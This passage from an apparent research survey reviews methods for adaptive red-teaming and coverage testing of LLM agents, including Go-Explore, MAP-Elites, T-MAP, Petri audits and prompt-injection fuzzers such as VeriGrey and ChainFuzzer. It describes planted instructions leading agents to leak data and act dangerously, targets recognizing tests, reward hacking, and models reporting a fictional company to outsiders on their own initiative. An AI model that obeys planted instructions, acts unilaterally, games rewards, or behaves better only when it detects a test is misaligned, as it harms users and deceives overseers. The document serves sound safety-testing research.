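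*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) separated the effect of branching from the effect of the signal used to choose which conversations to keep. It used *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of conversations going. At each of 12 turns, a tester model proposed two messages for each of four conversations, and the search kept four of the eight results. One version chose the four at random. Others ranked all eight by an AI judge's forecast or by a "value probe", a simple formula that predicts later judge scores from the target's internal activity.

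The targets were three Gemma 3 models, tested for 18 kinds of bad behavior. Even the random version reached higher peak scores than a standard Petri audit with the same number of tokens, and value probes raised peak scores by roughly 50% over the standard audit. Branching can thus help even without a signal to guide the choice, if a capable model proposes the moves, because a random choice among good proposals is much better than a random choice among all possible messages.

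A value probe can credit an innocuous early step for behavior that comes later. In its training data, a behavior that scores 1 adds 0.9 to the value of the turn before it, 0.81 to the turn before that, and so on. But the probe has to be trained on conversations in which the behavior occurred. If the target rarely misbehaves, Jao and Lampinen can take these conversations from a smaller or older model, but for a kind of failure that nobody has seen, there are no known examples to train on.

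### When the signal points the wrong way

A misleading signal can make tree search worse than random choice. Suppose a history has two possible next moves. The first always scores 0.4 but never leads to a failure. The second scores 0 unless it leads to a failure, which happens in one in 100 of its continuations. With c = 0.5, the standard rule gives the second move only about 9 of the first 1,000 visits, so the search has a 9% chance of finding a failure. Splitting the visits evenly would give the second move 500 visits and raise that chance to over 99%.

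More visits hardly help, because the bonus grows with the logarithm of the number of visits. After 100,000 visits, the second move has had only about 18 of them, and the chance of having found the failure is still only 17%. A simple precaution is to make some choices at random. If the tester picked evenly between the two moves in 100 of the first 1,000 visits, the second would get about 50 visits, and the chance of finding the failure would be around 40%.

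Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. Moss and colleagues found that their distance measure was a noisy guide, and for about the first 500 runs the tree search behaved much like direct simulation. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) warn that the search can settle on the best failure in one region and miss a more likely one elsewhere. They also note that no other single failure path can be more probable than the most likely one, but the search gives this upper limit only if it has really found the most likely failure.

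LLaVAShield's selection rule is especially likely to neglect innocuous steps. It multiplies the bonus by the branch's current score, rescaled from 0 to 1. If the rescaling turns the lowest score, 1, into 0, as the reward formula does, a branch whose reply scores 1 gets no bonus. If its one simulated continuation also scores 1, the branch's total stays at 0, and the rule will never return to it while any alternative has a higher total.

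Pruning removes such branches outright. It helped DialTree on average. In the smaller version, turning off both the format and topic rules lowered the average success rate over three targets from 76% to 51%. But that average is weak evidence about rare failures, and Guo and colleagues did not test whether pruning had removed any paths that would have succeeded later.

The topic rule may be less strict than it sounds. It drops a message only if the classifier assigns more than a 10% chance that the message contradicts the goal, so a merely unrelated request, such as updating some notes, could survive. The limit of 32 branches is stricter. If the other rules removed nothing and no branch succeeded early, each branch would have a one-in-two chance of surviving the third turn and a one-in-eight chance of surviving the fourth. But the limit keeps branches at random, so innocuous and suspicious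 ones are equally likely to survive it. If a misleading score decided which 32 to keep, the innocuous branches would be dropped first.

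## How do adaptive testers use what earlier attempts revealed?

Tree search needs a score that shows which conversations are getting closer to a failure, and often no such score exists. But testers can use earlier attempts in other ways. A tester can record which situations it has reached and explore from the less familiar ones. It can also keep the best test of each kind and try variations on it, or have a language model read the target's replies and decide what to do next.

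### Go-Explore returns to places it has reached before

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, designed an algorithm called Go-Explore for problems such as video games in which a player earns nothing until after a long series of correct moves. They argue that earlier programs failed at such games for two reasons. The programs lost track of promising places they had once reached, and they kept trying random actions on the way back, so they often didn't get there. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has visited and repeats four steps:

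1. Select: pick a situation from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return: go back to it without exploring on the way, for example by restoring a saved copy of the game.
3. Explore: take random actions from there.
4. Update: add any new situations to the archive, along with the actions that led to them.

An archive of every situation would be too large, so Go-Explore groups similar ones into *cells*, a form of state abstraction. A situation counts as new only if its cell is not yet in the archive. Otherwise, the program keeps whichever path to that cell scored higher or was shorter. For the Atari games, Ecoffet and colleagues shrank each screen image and put images that then looked alike into the same cell. If the cells are too fine, almost every image counts as new and the archive fills with near-duplicates, but if they are too coarse, nothing looks new and exploration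 stops.

In one experiment with Go-Explore, a simulated robot arm had to place an object on a particular shelf and got a reward only if it succeeded. A standard learning algorithm earned no reward in a billion frames of training. Go-Explore reliably found ways to place the object on each of the four shelves.

A tester can thus use novelty in place of a missing score. Suppose each cell records whether the office agent has opened the salary spreadsheet and whether it has added a write-up to the notes file. Request A leads to a new cell, even though a judge of harmful behavior would not flag it. Request B then leads to another new cell, and from there one action in 20 (request C) leaks the salaries.

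However, sending B before A leads to the same cell. If the tester takes that route first, it will discard the path A, B as a repeat. To find the leak, it must then send B followed by C in a single burst of exploration, and two random actions have only a 1 in 400 chance of doing that. If cells also recorded which request came first, the tester would avoid this problem but have more cells to explore.

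### MAP-Elites keeps the best test of each kind

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, which also uses cells, but each cell stands for a kind of solution. The user chooses a performance measure and a few properties, then divides those properties into a grid. For example, the grid might hold the fastest robot found so far for each combination of height and weight. For the office agent, it could hold the test that came closest to a failure for each combination of tool and type of confidential data.

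The algorithm starts with random solutions. It picks a filled cell at random, makes a slightly changed copy of the solution there (a *mutation*), and runs the copy to see how well it performs and which cell it belongs to. The copy takes that cell if the cell is empty or holds a worse solution. A mutation can belong to a cell far from its parent's, so progress in one cell may help with another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which this produced better solutions than a separate search for each cell.

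Ecoffet and colleagues point out that Go-Explore extends a saved path, while MAP-Elites modifies a solution and runs it again. A MAP-Elites tester therefore never needs to restore a session halfway through, which is difficult when the agent changes files and accounts. However, changing an early message can alter every reply after it.

An empty cell in MAP-Elites may mean that no solution of that kind exists or that the search failed to find one. A filled cell does not necessarily contain a failure, as Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) show in *Manifold of Failure*. They used MAP-Elites to test single messages, with a 25 × 25 grid based on two properties of the wording, and gave each search method 15,000 queries. On gpt-oss-20b, PAIR, a method in which a model repeatedly revises a message, filled 63% of the grid and found failures in 73 cells. MAP-Elites filled 36% and found failures in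 146 cells, while random search found failures in 3.

On GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites filled 72% of the grid and found no failures. A failure required a score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the highest score was 0.50. The average was 0.47, so most of the filled cells would have counted as failures with a threshold of 0.4.

### Go-Explore against GPT-4o-mini

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, adapted Go-Explore to test a GPT-4o-mini agent with tools for files, email, web access and running commands. They planted malicious instructions in some of the files and tested whether the agent would follow them. Their main results come from 28 search runs, each of which lasted between 20 seconds and three minutes and explored sequences of at most six steps.

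They counted a *finding* whenever a session triggered one of their security rules. They counted a *verified attack* only if the agent had also read a planted instruction and immediately afterward succeeded in taking a dangerous action. Between 70% and 90% of the findings were false alarms.

The team compared two state abstractions. The simpler one identified a state only by the names of the tools the agent had used. Refusals involve no tools, so they all looked alike, and 96% of the attempted attacks fell into one cell. The more detailed version added the tools' inputs and outputs and the user's recent messages. The researchers ran both versions for 90 seconds with each of five random seeds.

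| Random seed | Findings, tool names only | Findings, detailed abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean ± standard deviation | 1.8 ± 1.3 | 4.6 ± 6.0 |

The detailed abstraction's much higher average comes entirely from seed 42. Without that seed, both abstractions average 1.75. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the seed mattered more than the abstraction, and that comparisons based on a single seed are unreliable. They still recommend the simpler abstraction because it produced six verified attacks. Those came from one longer run that also had a filter against suspicious prompts, so the comparison with the detailed abstraction isn't fair.

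The experiment on rewards has a similar weakness. The researchers gave the search extra points for severe findings and for sessions in which a planted instruction led to a dangerous action. With the detailed abstraction, findings fell from 16 to 1 and tool calls from 84 to 7. They attribute this to the search settling too early on a few high-scoring states. But they used only seed 42, the outlier, and none of the 16 findings in the run without the extra points was a verified attack. The result therefore shows that exploration collapsed in one run, but it doesn't show that the rewards caused the search to miss real failures. With the simpler abstraction, the extra points raised findings from 2 to 18, and again none was a verified attack.

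In a separate experiment, the team ran up to 100 testers with different seeds for 60 seconds each. Without the filter, about 20 testers found four types of attack. Adding more testers raised the number of verified attacks, to 54 with 100 testers, but revealed no new types. With the filter, only one type remained, however many testers ran. The testers may have stopped at four types because the target had only four kinds of weakness in this environment, or because they had no way of reaching a fifth.

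About 10% of the attacks took two steps, 54% took three and 36% took four. These lengths don't measure bug depth, because nobody checked which steps had to come in that order, and the six-step limit ruled out longer chains.

The study covers one model from 2024, and all but one of its main comparisons use a single seed. Its results support the claim that adaptive searches need repeating more strongly than the claim that any one version of Go-Explore works best.

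### T-MAP learns from what the agent did

*T-MAP* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to agents and uses their trajectories to decide how to change each test. Its grid combines eight kinds of harm with eight styles of request. Each of the 64 cells stores the most successful prompt so far and the agent's resulting trajectory.

Each new test starts from a *parent cell*, which contains a successful prompt, and a *target cell*, which the algorithm picks at random from the whole grid. One model reads the trajectories from both cells and notes why the parent's prompt worked and the target's did not. A second model uses these notes to write a new prompt for the target cell. The second model can also use a graph of tool calls, which records how often one tool succeeded when called directly after another and the reasons for any failures.

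A judge then assigns the new trajectory one of four levels: refusal, error, partly achieved harm or fully achieved harm. If this level is higher than that of the prompt already in the cell, the new prompt replaces it. If the levels are equal, the judge compares the two trajectories and keeps the prompt whose trajectory came closer to the intended harm.

The researchers tested agents based on GPT-5-mini in five environments, with tools for Slack, Gmail, web browsing, files and running code. They compared T-MAP with four simpler methods and allowed up to 300 prompts per environment. The table gives averages over the five environments.

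| Method | Cells where the agent refused | Cells with fully achieved harm | Different successful tool sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell, no search | 87.8% | 1.9% | 1.2 |
| Repeated new prompts | 63.1% | 10.0% | 6.0 |
| Revision of each cell's own prompt | 50.3% | 15.6% | 9.2 |
| Mutation without trajectory analysis | 23.1% | 32.5% | 12.8 |
| T-MAP | 12.5% | 57.8% | 21.8 |

The percentages describe the best prompt in each cell, so they are not failure rates for typical prompts. T-MAP also makes more model calls than the other methods for the same number of prompts. Still, the trajectories helped. In an ablation, removing the tool graph lowered the share of cells with fully achieved harm from 58% to 46%, and removing the comparison of trajectories lowered it to 50%.

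*T-MAP* warns that an attacker could fill most of the grid without finding diverse attacks, by rewording requests that lead to the same actions. In its results, an average of about 37 of the 64 cells contained a fully successful prompt, but there were only about 22 different tool sequences, so at least 15 cells repeated a sequence from another cell. Counting tool sequences can also miss differences in harm, since reading a file and then sending an email can be harmless or can leak salaries, depending on the file.

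The results also show that finding no failures in one search space is weak evidence about another. In the study by Munshi and colleagues, MAP-Elites found no failures in GPT-5-Mini with 15,000 single messages, while T-MAP found many in agents based on the same model with a few hundred prompts per environment. The judges and definitions of failure differed, but the possible failures also differed, because only the agents could do harm through tools.

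T-MAP gives the tester little control over the order of actions, because the tester writes one prompt and the agent decides which actions to take and when. The tool graph covers only pairs of consecutive calls, so it would not directly connect opening a spreadsheet with sending an email five steps later.

### Petri uses a language model as the tester

A language model can also adapt by reading the conversation and deciding what to try next, without a grid or an archive. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) works this way. A researcher writes *seed instructions*, which briefly describe a scenario and what to look for in it. A model called the auditor then acts as the tester. It writes the target's initial instructions, invents tools, plays the user, and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. If an approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something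 else, or start over.

At launch, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions against 14 models. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores per target. The judges scored on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user and self-preservation.

Early versions of the auditors adapted poorly, asking leading questions or giving up after one refusal. They seldom used rollback, and instead repeated the refused request or applied more pressure, which usually led to more refusals. Anthropic rewrote the auditors' instructions to encourage earlier and more strategic rollbacks. It also found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios, so humans still had to supply the main ideas.

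Petri gives each seed a separate auditor. An auditor can use what happened in its own session, including the branches it abandoned, but not what happened in other sessions. If one auditor discovers that the office agent copies salaries into its notes, the researcher has to read the transcripts and write new seeds to follow up in other sessions.

*Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that two runs of the same seed are not really repeats, because the auditor invents different data, user replies and surroundings each time. The judge adds further variation, as the correlation between its scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85 when it scored the same transcripts twice.

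Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and made the scenarios more realistic. Version 3.0 separated the auditor and target into components that users can modify independently, and introduced Dish, an add-on that runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in real use. Anthropic also handed the project over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, the surrounding software supplies the system prompt and tools in a Dish audit, but the auditor can still roll back and explore other branches.

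### When the target recognizes the test

Much of the work on Petri since its launch addresses *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognize a test. A model that behaves better during tests will look safer than it is. An artificial scenario can also produce failures that would not occur in real use. In Anthropic's original experiments, models sometimes tried to report a fictional company to outsiders for dumping clean water into the ocean, perhaps because the scenario read like a story about a cover-up.

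Many small details showed that the messages came from auditors. Anthropic compared them with messages from human users and found that the auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Some transcripts also contained dates from before the target's training data ended, which could not happen in a live conversation.

In Petri 2.0, a second model checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that seem unrealistic to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote the existing seeds to add concrete detail and make opportunities for misbehavior less obvious. For Claude models, the two changes together reduced the rate at which targets said they were being tested by a median of 47%. The check alone reduced it by 37% and the new seeds alone by 22%. In the current version, the check is off by default, according to Meridian Labs. If the checking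 model refuses to answer or gives an invalid response, the auditor's move goes through anyway, according to Petri's release notes.

The added realism also led several targets to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed the opportunity, which now came later and among more mundane material. A lower score could therefore mean that the target never noticed the chance to misbehave.

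A target model may recognize a test without saying so, so its statements give only a lower bound on its awareness. Researchers therefore also use the *realism win rate*. They show the target an audit transcript alongside a transcript of real use and measure how often it picks the audit as more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the audit half the time.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to raise this win rate by having the target model criticize the test. For each move, the auditor drafts four candidates, then revises them after another copy of the target model suggests how to make each more realistic. That copy then picks the version that looks most like real use. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% with Sonnet 4.6 as the target, from 14% to 23% with Gemini 3.5 Flash,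 from 2% to 7% with Opus 4.8, and from 1% to 6% with GPT-5.5. Even the improved audits were therefore easy to recognize.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested whether the extra computing power would be better used for search. They gave a standard auditor 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches, which took a roughly similar amount of computing power. The branch with the worst behavior was more concerning than the realistic audits but much less realistic. The most realistic branch for Sonnet 4.6 won 18% of comparisons, against 28% for the method with criticism. Part of the gap may be due to length, since the selected branches had three to five times as many words as standard audits. For finding misbehavior in current models, they favor the additional turns, because these models rarely seem to behave well just for the test. Realism matters more if a tester suspects that a target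 is behaving well for that reason.

More realistic audits do not always reveal more misbehavior. With the more realistic audits, concerning behavior rose in the two Claude models and Gemini but fell in GPT-5.5. These audits were also more gradual and less blunt, drifted further from the seed instructions, and no longer included the situations that had led GPT-5.5 to take drastic action. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In audits for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task), this raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% but did not significantly change how often the models reward hacked.

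Testers have less to simulate when they start from a real session. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives the target the beginning of a real, harmless coding session and lets the auditor continue it for several turns. This makes the history realistic but leaves the tester less freedom to rearrange its events.

### Success narrows the search

An adaptive tester learns mostly from the failures it finds, so its later attempts tend to resemble them. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured diversity as the average difference in meaning between attempts at the same goal. The tester was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the target was a small Phi model. After each round of attempts, training made successful messages more likely. The target was also learning to refuse them.

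After 24 updates in each of three runs, diversity had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its starting level, while the success rate of first attempts against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, diversity first rose well above its starting level, so a shorter experiment could have led to the conclusion that diversity increases.

A tester's attempts may become less diverse because the target learns to block some approaches, leaving fewer that work. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested this by leaving the target unchanged. Diversity fell faster, to 50% of its starting level after 12 updates, compared with 89% when the target was also learning. Attempts most similar to an earlier success succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those most similar to an earlier failure, so rewarding a tester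 only for success encourages repetition. The study ran each condition only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Concentrating on a failure already found can make a tester miss a rarer one. Suppose a rare failure appears in one of every 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, and the tester has 1,000 runs. Random sampling has a 63% chance of finding it. Now suppose the tester quickly discovers a different, common failure and spends 900 of the runs on variations of it, none of which can trigger the rare one. The other 100 runs have a 10% chance of finding the rare failure. If 30% of the variations cause failures, the tester will report about 270 and appear far more productive than with random sampling, which may have found only a few.

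Concentrating tests around earlier failures is useful if the failures are related. A tester who has found one way for the office agent to leak salaries may find others by changing the recipient or the file. Similar tests can also check whether a repair works for more than the original example. However, testers may mistake a large number of similar failures for a thorough search.

Grids and cells prevent some of the narrowing, but only for the properties they record. A MAP-Elites grid based on type of harm and style of request can fill up with tests that all use the same three tools in the same order. To find failures that depend on the order of actions, the tester would need cells that distinguish between orders, and the number of cells grows quickly as the sequences get longer.

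Another approach is to reward the tester for variety. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added this reward to the training of an 8-billion-parameter tester. The tester's successful attempts became more varied, and it did better on kinds of goals it had not trained on but slightly worse on familiar ones. But with some other settings, including those that had worked best without the variety reward, training collapsed and the tester rarely succeeded even on familiar goals.

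## What do coverage measures count, and do they predict failures?

An agent has four tools, a, b, c and d, and a tester has run two tests. In one, the agent used the tools in the order a, b, c, d, and in the other it used them in reverse. How much the two tests cover depends on what the tester counts:

| Items counted | Covered | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Ordered pairs, gaps allowed | 12 | 12 | 100% |
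| Ordered pairs, one tool immediately after the other | 6 | 12 | 50% |
| Ordered triples, gaps allowed | 8 | 24 | 33% |
| Complete orders of all four tools | 2 | 24 | 8% |

If a failure occurs only when the agent uses a, then c, then b, both tests will miss it, even though they cover every tool and every ordered pair. A coverage figure therefore means little without a list of the items it counts.

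Researchers have proposed coverage measures for AI agents that count tools, the paths an agent takes through them, and branches in the program around the model. Other proposed measures count abstract states, written instructions, and patterns of activity inside the model.

### Code branches

Every agent combines a language model with a *harness*, the ordinary software that sends the model its messages, runs the tools it calls and keeps track of the session. Developers can measure coverage of the harness as they would for any other program. Line coverage is the share of lines that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes in the code that the tests trigger.

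Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured line and branch coverage for the test suites of ten widely used open-source agents. On average, the suites ran 44% of the lines and 41% of the branches in code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a reply or carries out a requested tool call. Line coverage ranged from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code.

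The researchers also sampled 700 decisions from this code and sorted them by purpose. The tests had produced every outcome (full coverage) for only 25.57% of the decisions, and had never reached 49.86% of them. Full coverage was above average for decisions about tool calls, at 38.18%, and lowest for decisions that control the agent's overall workflow, at 14.29% (14 of 98). The tests never reached 63% of those workflow decisions. For decisions about recovering from errors, full coverage was 17.65%.

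Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because they follow an explicit format that a developer can imitate. A workflow decision depends on earlier interactions and the state built up during the session, so a developer has to recreate that history before testing it. The least-tested decisions therefore seem to be among those where the order of events is most likely to matter.

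Even full branch coverage would leave much of an agent's behavior untested. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriGrey* that an agent can run the same code while doing very different things, because the model makes the important choices. When the office agent opens the salary spreadsheet, the file tool may run the same lines as when it opens a lunch menu.

### Tools and paths

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents, defines five coverage measures. Three of them are simple fractions that ignore order:

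- the share of the agent's tools that it used in at least one test
- the share of tool settings that the tests tried at their extreme values
- the share of the language models the agent is supposed to work with that the tester tried

The fourth measure, path coverage, does take account of order. A path is the complete sequence of actions and tool calls in a run. Path coverage is the number of different paths seen so far, divided by an estimate of how many exist. Nobody can list every path of an open-ended agent, so Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area from a sample. If the tester has seen d different paths, f₁ of them exactly once and f₂ of them exactly twice, then

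estimated number of paths = d + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Suppose that an agent used four tools in the same order in two runs and in the reverse order in a third. Then d = 2, f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 1, so the estimate is 2.5 paths and the coverage is 80%. Yet four tools can be ordered in 24 ways even if the agent uses each only once. If the agent takes a third path in a fourth run, the estimate rises to 5 and the coverage falls to 60%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the score can drop temporarily when a tester discovers something new.

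The formula's estimate also depends on where the sample comes from. An ecologist who sets traps only in a forest can't estimate the number of species in a nearby lake. Likewise, the estimate doesn't include paths that the agent takes only after a request the tester never makes.

### A percentage without a total

The fifth measure counts states. Bhardwaj describes a state by the agent's position in its workflow, the values of its variables, and a short code computed from the recent conversation. Free text makes the number of such states practically unlimited, so the tester first applies a state abstraction that treats many of them as the same. If the tests then reach n different abstract states, the coverage is

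1 − exp(−n/λ)

where λ is a constant that the tester chooses. It is supposed to equal the number of distinct states that one would expect for this type of agent.

The formula doesn't use the total number of states, so its result, a number between 0 and 1, isn't the share of states covered, although it looks like one. If the tests have reached 50 states, the coverage is 86% with λ = 25, 63% with λ = 50, 39% with λ = 100, and 22% with λ = 200. For any given λ, the result is the same whether those 50 are all of the agent's possible states or 1% of 5,000.

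The score is hard to interpret even if λ is exactly right. For the office agent, a tester could record whether salary figures have reached each of the session, the notes file and the outgoing mail. These three yes-or-no facts give at most eight states. A tester who sets λ to 8 and reaches all eight gets a score of 63%, because 1 − exp(−1) = 0.63. To get above 95%, the tests would need to reach about three times as many states as expected. When the states can be listed, as here, the fraction of them reached is more informative.

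Bhardwaj chose the exponential form because the number of states an agent can have has no natural upper limit and because each new state should add less than the one before. He concedes that setting λ is circular, since the tester has to estimate it from test runs before using it to judge how complete the tests are. The score can rank two test suites for the same agent if the abstraction and λ stay the same, but the number of states, n, would always give the same ranking without implying that the total is known.

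The choice of λ also affects the overall score, which is the geometric mean of the five measures (the fifth root of their product). In the example with 50 states, raising λ from 25 to 200 would cut the overall score by about 24%, even if the tests and the agent stayed the same.

### Written instructions and internal activity

Some agents load *skills*, files of instructions for a type of task such as editing spreadsheets. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) turns each testable instruction into a constraint of the form "when this condition holds, the agent shall do this". One constraint requires the agent to use Excel formulas when it adds calculated values to a spreadsheet. A run covers the constraint if the agent adds such values, whether or not it uses formulas. A judge then decides whether the agent obeyed.

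This measure has a definite total, the number of constraints in the skill. Tan and colleagues applied it to runs of five combinations of agent and model on SkillsBench, a benchmark of tasks that come with skills. On average, the runs covered between 38.66% and 45.51% of the constraints, so success on the benchmark leaves more than half of them untested. An AI judge decided whether a run had covered a constraint, and it agreed with humans 88.58% of the time.

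A test can cover a constraint without trying all the different histories that can lead up to it. Suppose the office agent has a skill that forbids putting salary figures in emails to clients. If the tester requests B, A, C (update the notes, average the salaries, email the notes), the agent sends a harmless file, so it passes and the constraint counts as covered. The order A, B, C would have leaked the salaries, but running it would not raise the coverage.

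Other researchers measure coverage inside the model. A neural network is made of many simple units called neurons, which each input activates to different degrees. Traditional neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above some threshold. This measure has a serious flaw for safety tests of language models, because almost any new text activates neurons that earlier tests didn't, even if the text has nothing to do with safety.

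In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to count only the internal activity that matters for safety. They give the model 100 harmful prompts and find the 64 main directions in which its internal activity varies. They then measure how strongly each test prompt activates these directions. Three of RACC's six criteria count individual directions. For example, one measures the share of directions that at least one test prompt activates strongly. The other three count combinations, such as pairs of directions that the same prompt activates together, and one measures the share of such pairs.

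The researchers tested the criteria by starting with harmful prompts from SorryBench, a safety benchmark, and adding the same number of prompts of different types. The table gives the average change in coverage over three models.

| Prompts added | Average of five neuron measures | Average of the six RACC criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | +21.6% | +0.8% |
| More harmful prompts from the benchmark | +8.7% | +5.8% |
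| Prompts known to have caused a failure | +9.6% | +7.7% |

Neuron coverage rose most when Wei and colleagues added harmless prompts, which were irrelevant to the testing. RACC barely rose for those prompts, but it rose only slightly more for prompts known to cause failures than for other harmful prompts. It therefore seems better at filtering out irrelevant tests than at identifying the ones that cause failures. The researchers used single prompts and models of about seven billion parameters, so the results don't show whether RACC would change if the turns of a conversation were reordered. RACC also requires access to the model's internal activity, which most outside testers of commercial models don't have.

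### Coverage as a guide to search

A tester can also use coverage to guide a search. In *greybox fuzzing*, a common method for testing ordinary software, a program changes existing inputs and records which parts of the code each new input reaches. It saves any input that reaches new code and changes it further. Zhang and colleagues note that OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service for open-source software, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities this way.

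VeriGrey, a system for testing agents, records the sequence of tool calls instead of code branches. If an input makes the agent produce a sequence it hasn't produced before, VeriGrey saves the input for further variation. The number of variations goes up by one if the agent used a new tool, by one if it made a new transition from one tool to another, and by one if the complete sequence was new. Because the record keeps the order of calls, updating notes before opening a spreadsheet counts as a different sequence from updating them afterward.

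The team tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging services. The data that the agent reads contains planted instructions, and the agent fails if it carries them out. Each campaign had up to 100 runs. VeriGrey uses feedback from tool calls and also rewrites inputs more effectively, so the team switched off each feature in turn. The table gives the average share of planted tasks that an agent based on GPT-4.1 carried out at least once.

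| Version | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriGrey | 70.7% | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% |
| Better rewriting, no feedback | 59.6% | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| Feedback, simpler rewriting | 44.0% | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% |
| Baseline with neither | 37.7% | 55.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% |

The full system beat the baseline by 33 points, but most of that gain came from the rewriting. With the better rewriting, feedback added 11.1 points overall and doubled the result on hard tasks, which typically take more steps. With the simpler rewriting, feedback added only 6.3 points overall and 2.1 on hard tasks. New tool sequences seem to be a useful guide to failures that take many steps, if the tester also has a good way to produce inputs. This analysis covered only one model. With agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-3, the full system's lead over the baseline was smaller, at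 10.6 and 14.1 points.

The signal may weaken in longer campaigns. An agent with 20 tools has only 20 tools and 400 transitions between tools to try for the first time, but the number of complete sequences is practically unlimited. Once the agent has used most tools and transitions, nearly every long run will still count as new because its full sequence is new, so the tester learns little about which inputs are worth varying. VeriGrey also records the details of each call, so opening two different files counts as two different events. This can distinguish opening a salary spreadsheet from opening a lunch menu, but it makes even more runs count as new.

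*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) first analyzes an agent's code to find tools that can do something dangerous with the data they receive, such as running it as a command. It then works backward to find other tools that could supply this data, either directly or through a file or database. This produces a list of chains, each an ordered series of tools. For each chain, the system writes a request and revises it until the agent follows the chain reliably. Finally, it checks whether unsafe data at the start of the chain causes harm at the end.

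ChainFuzzer extracted 2,388 chains from 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools, and got the agents to follow 2,213 of them in all five runs. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications, and 302 of them (82.74%) required several tools. Since one tool's output feeds the next, these failures depend on order and have a bug depth of at least 2. However, the 82.74% doesn't show how common such failures are among all agent failures, because ChainFuzzer was built to look for chains.

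In ablations, Wu and colleagues removed parts of ChainFuzzer to measure how much each contributed. Without the analysis that extracts chains, it found 63 vulnerabilities, which is also the number that need only one tool. Without the step that revises requests until the agent follows the chain, it found 96, and without varying the unsafe data it found 132. They did not compare ChainFuzzer with another tool, so we don't know how many vulnerabilities a simpler search would have found with the same 121 million tokens.

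ChainFuzzer also gives a measure of coverage, since the agents followed 93% of the extracted chains. The researchers checked a sample of 200 chains by hand and found 183 entirely correct. But this check could not reveal chains that the analysis had missed, and missed chains don't lower the 93% either.

### Does higher coverage mean more failures found?

Under strict conditions, coverage gives the exact probability that tests will find a failure. Suppose a failure depends on one ordered triple of tools, every triple is equally likely to be the cause, and the failure occurs whenever the agent uses those tools in that order. The probability of finding the failure is then the share of triples covered. For the two tests at the start of this section, that is 8/24, or one in three. NIST's six tests for four events cover all 24 triples, so they are certain to find it. Both sets of tests cover 100%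 of tools and ordered pairs, so those measures can't show which set is better.

If the failure appears in only 10% of the runs that contain the triple, the chance of finding it falls to 3% for the two tests and 10% for the six, although their coverage stays the same.

Bhardwaj proposes that, under certain conditions on how faults are distributed, a test suite with higher coverage on all five of his measures will find at least as many faults on average as one with lower coverage. He cites his experiments as support, but their published results concern token use, cost and response times. Experiments with deliberately introduced faults are still in preparation. The opening example shows why the distribution of faults matters. A single test in which the agent uses only a, c and b, in that order, covers fewer tools and fewer pairs than the original two tests, but it finds the failure they miss.

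Xiong and colleagues introduced small artificial errors into the code that depends on the model's output and checked whether any existing test detected them. On average, the tests detected 33.60% of the errors. Another 38.36% were in code that no test ran, and 25.92% were in code that tests ran without detecting the error. The tests therefore missed more than 40% of the errors in the code they ran.

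Across the ten agents, line coverage and the share of errors caught have a correlation of 0.97, calculated from the published figures. Part of this correlation is unavoidable because a test can't catch an error in code that it never runs. Agents with similar coverage can still differ considerably in the share of errors caught. For example, Aider's tests covered 54% of the lines and caught 35% of the errors, while OpenClaw's covered 57% and caught 53%. These are coding errors in the harness, so the correlation doesn't show whether coverage predicts bad choices by the model.

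The same team built HarnessTester, which writes new tests for code that existing tests don't reach. It increased line coverage by 76% more than the strongest competing tool did. Its tests found 43 of 250 real bugs from the agents' past, compared with 2 for the best competitor. It also found 122 bugs in current versions, 69 of which the developers have confirmed. Higher coverage came with many more real bugs found, but HarnessTester also builds more realistic test conditions, which could explain both.

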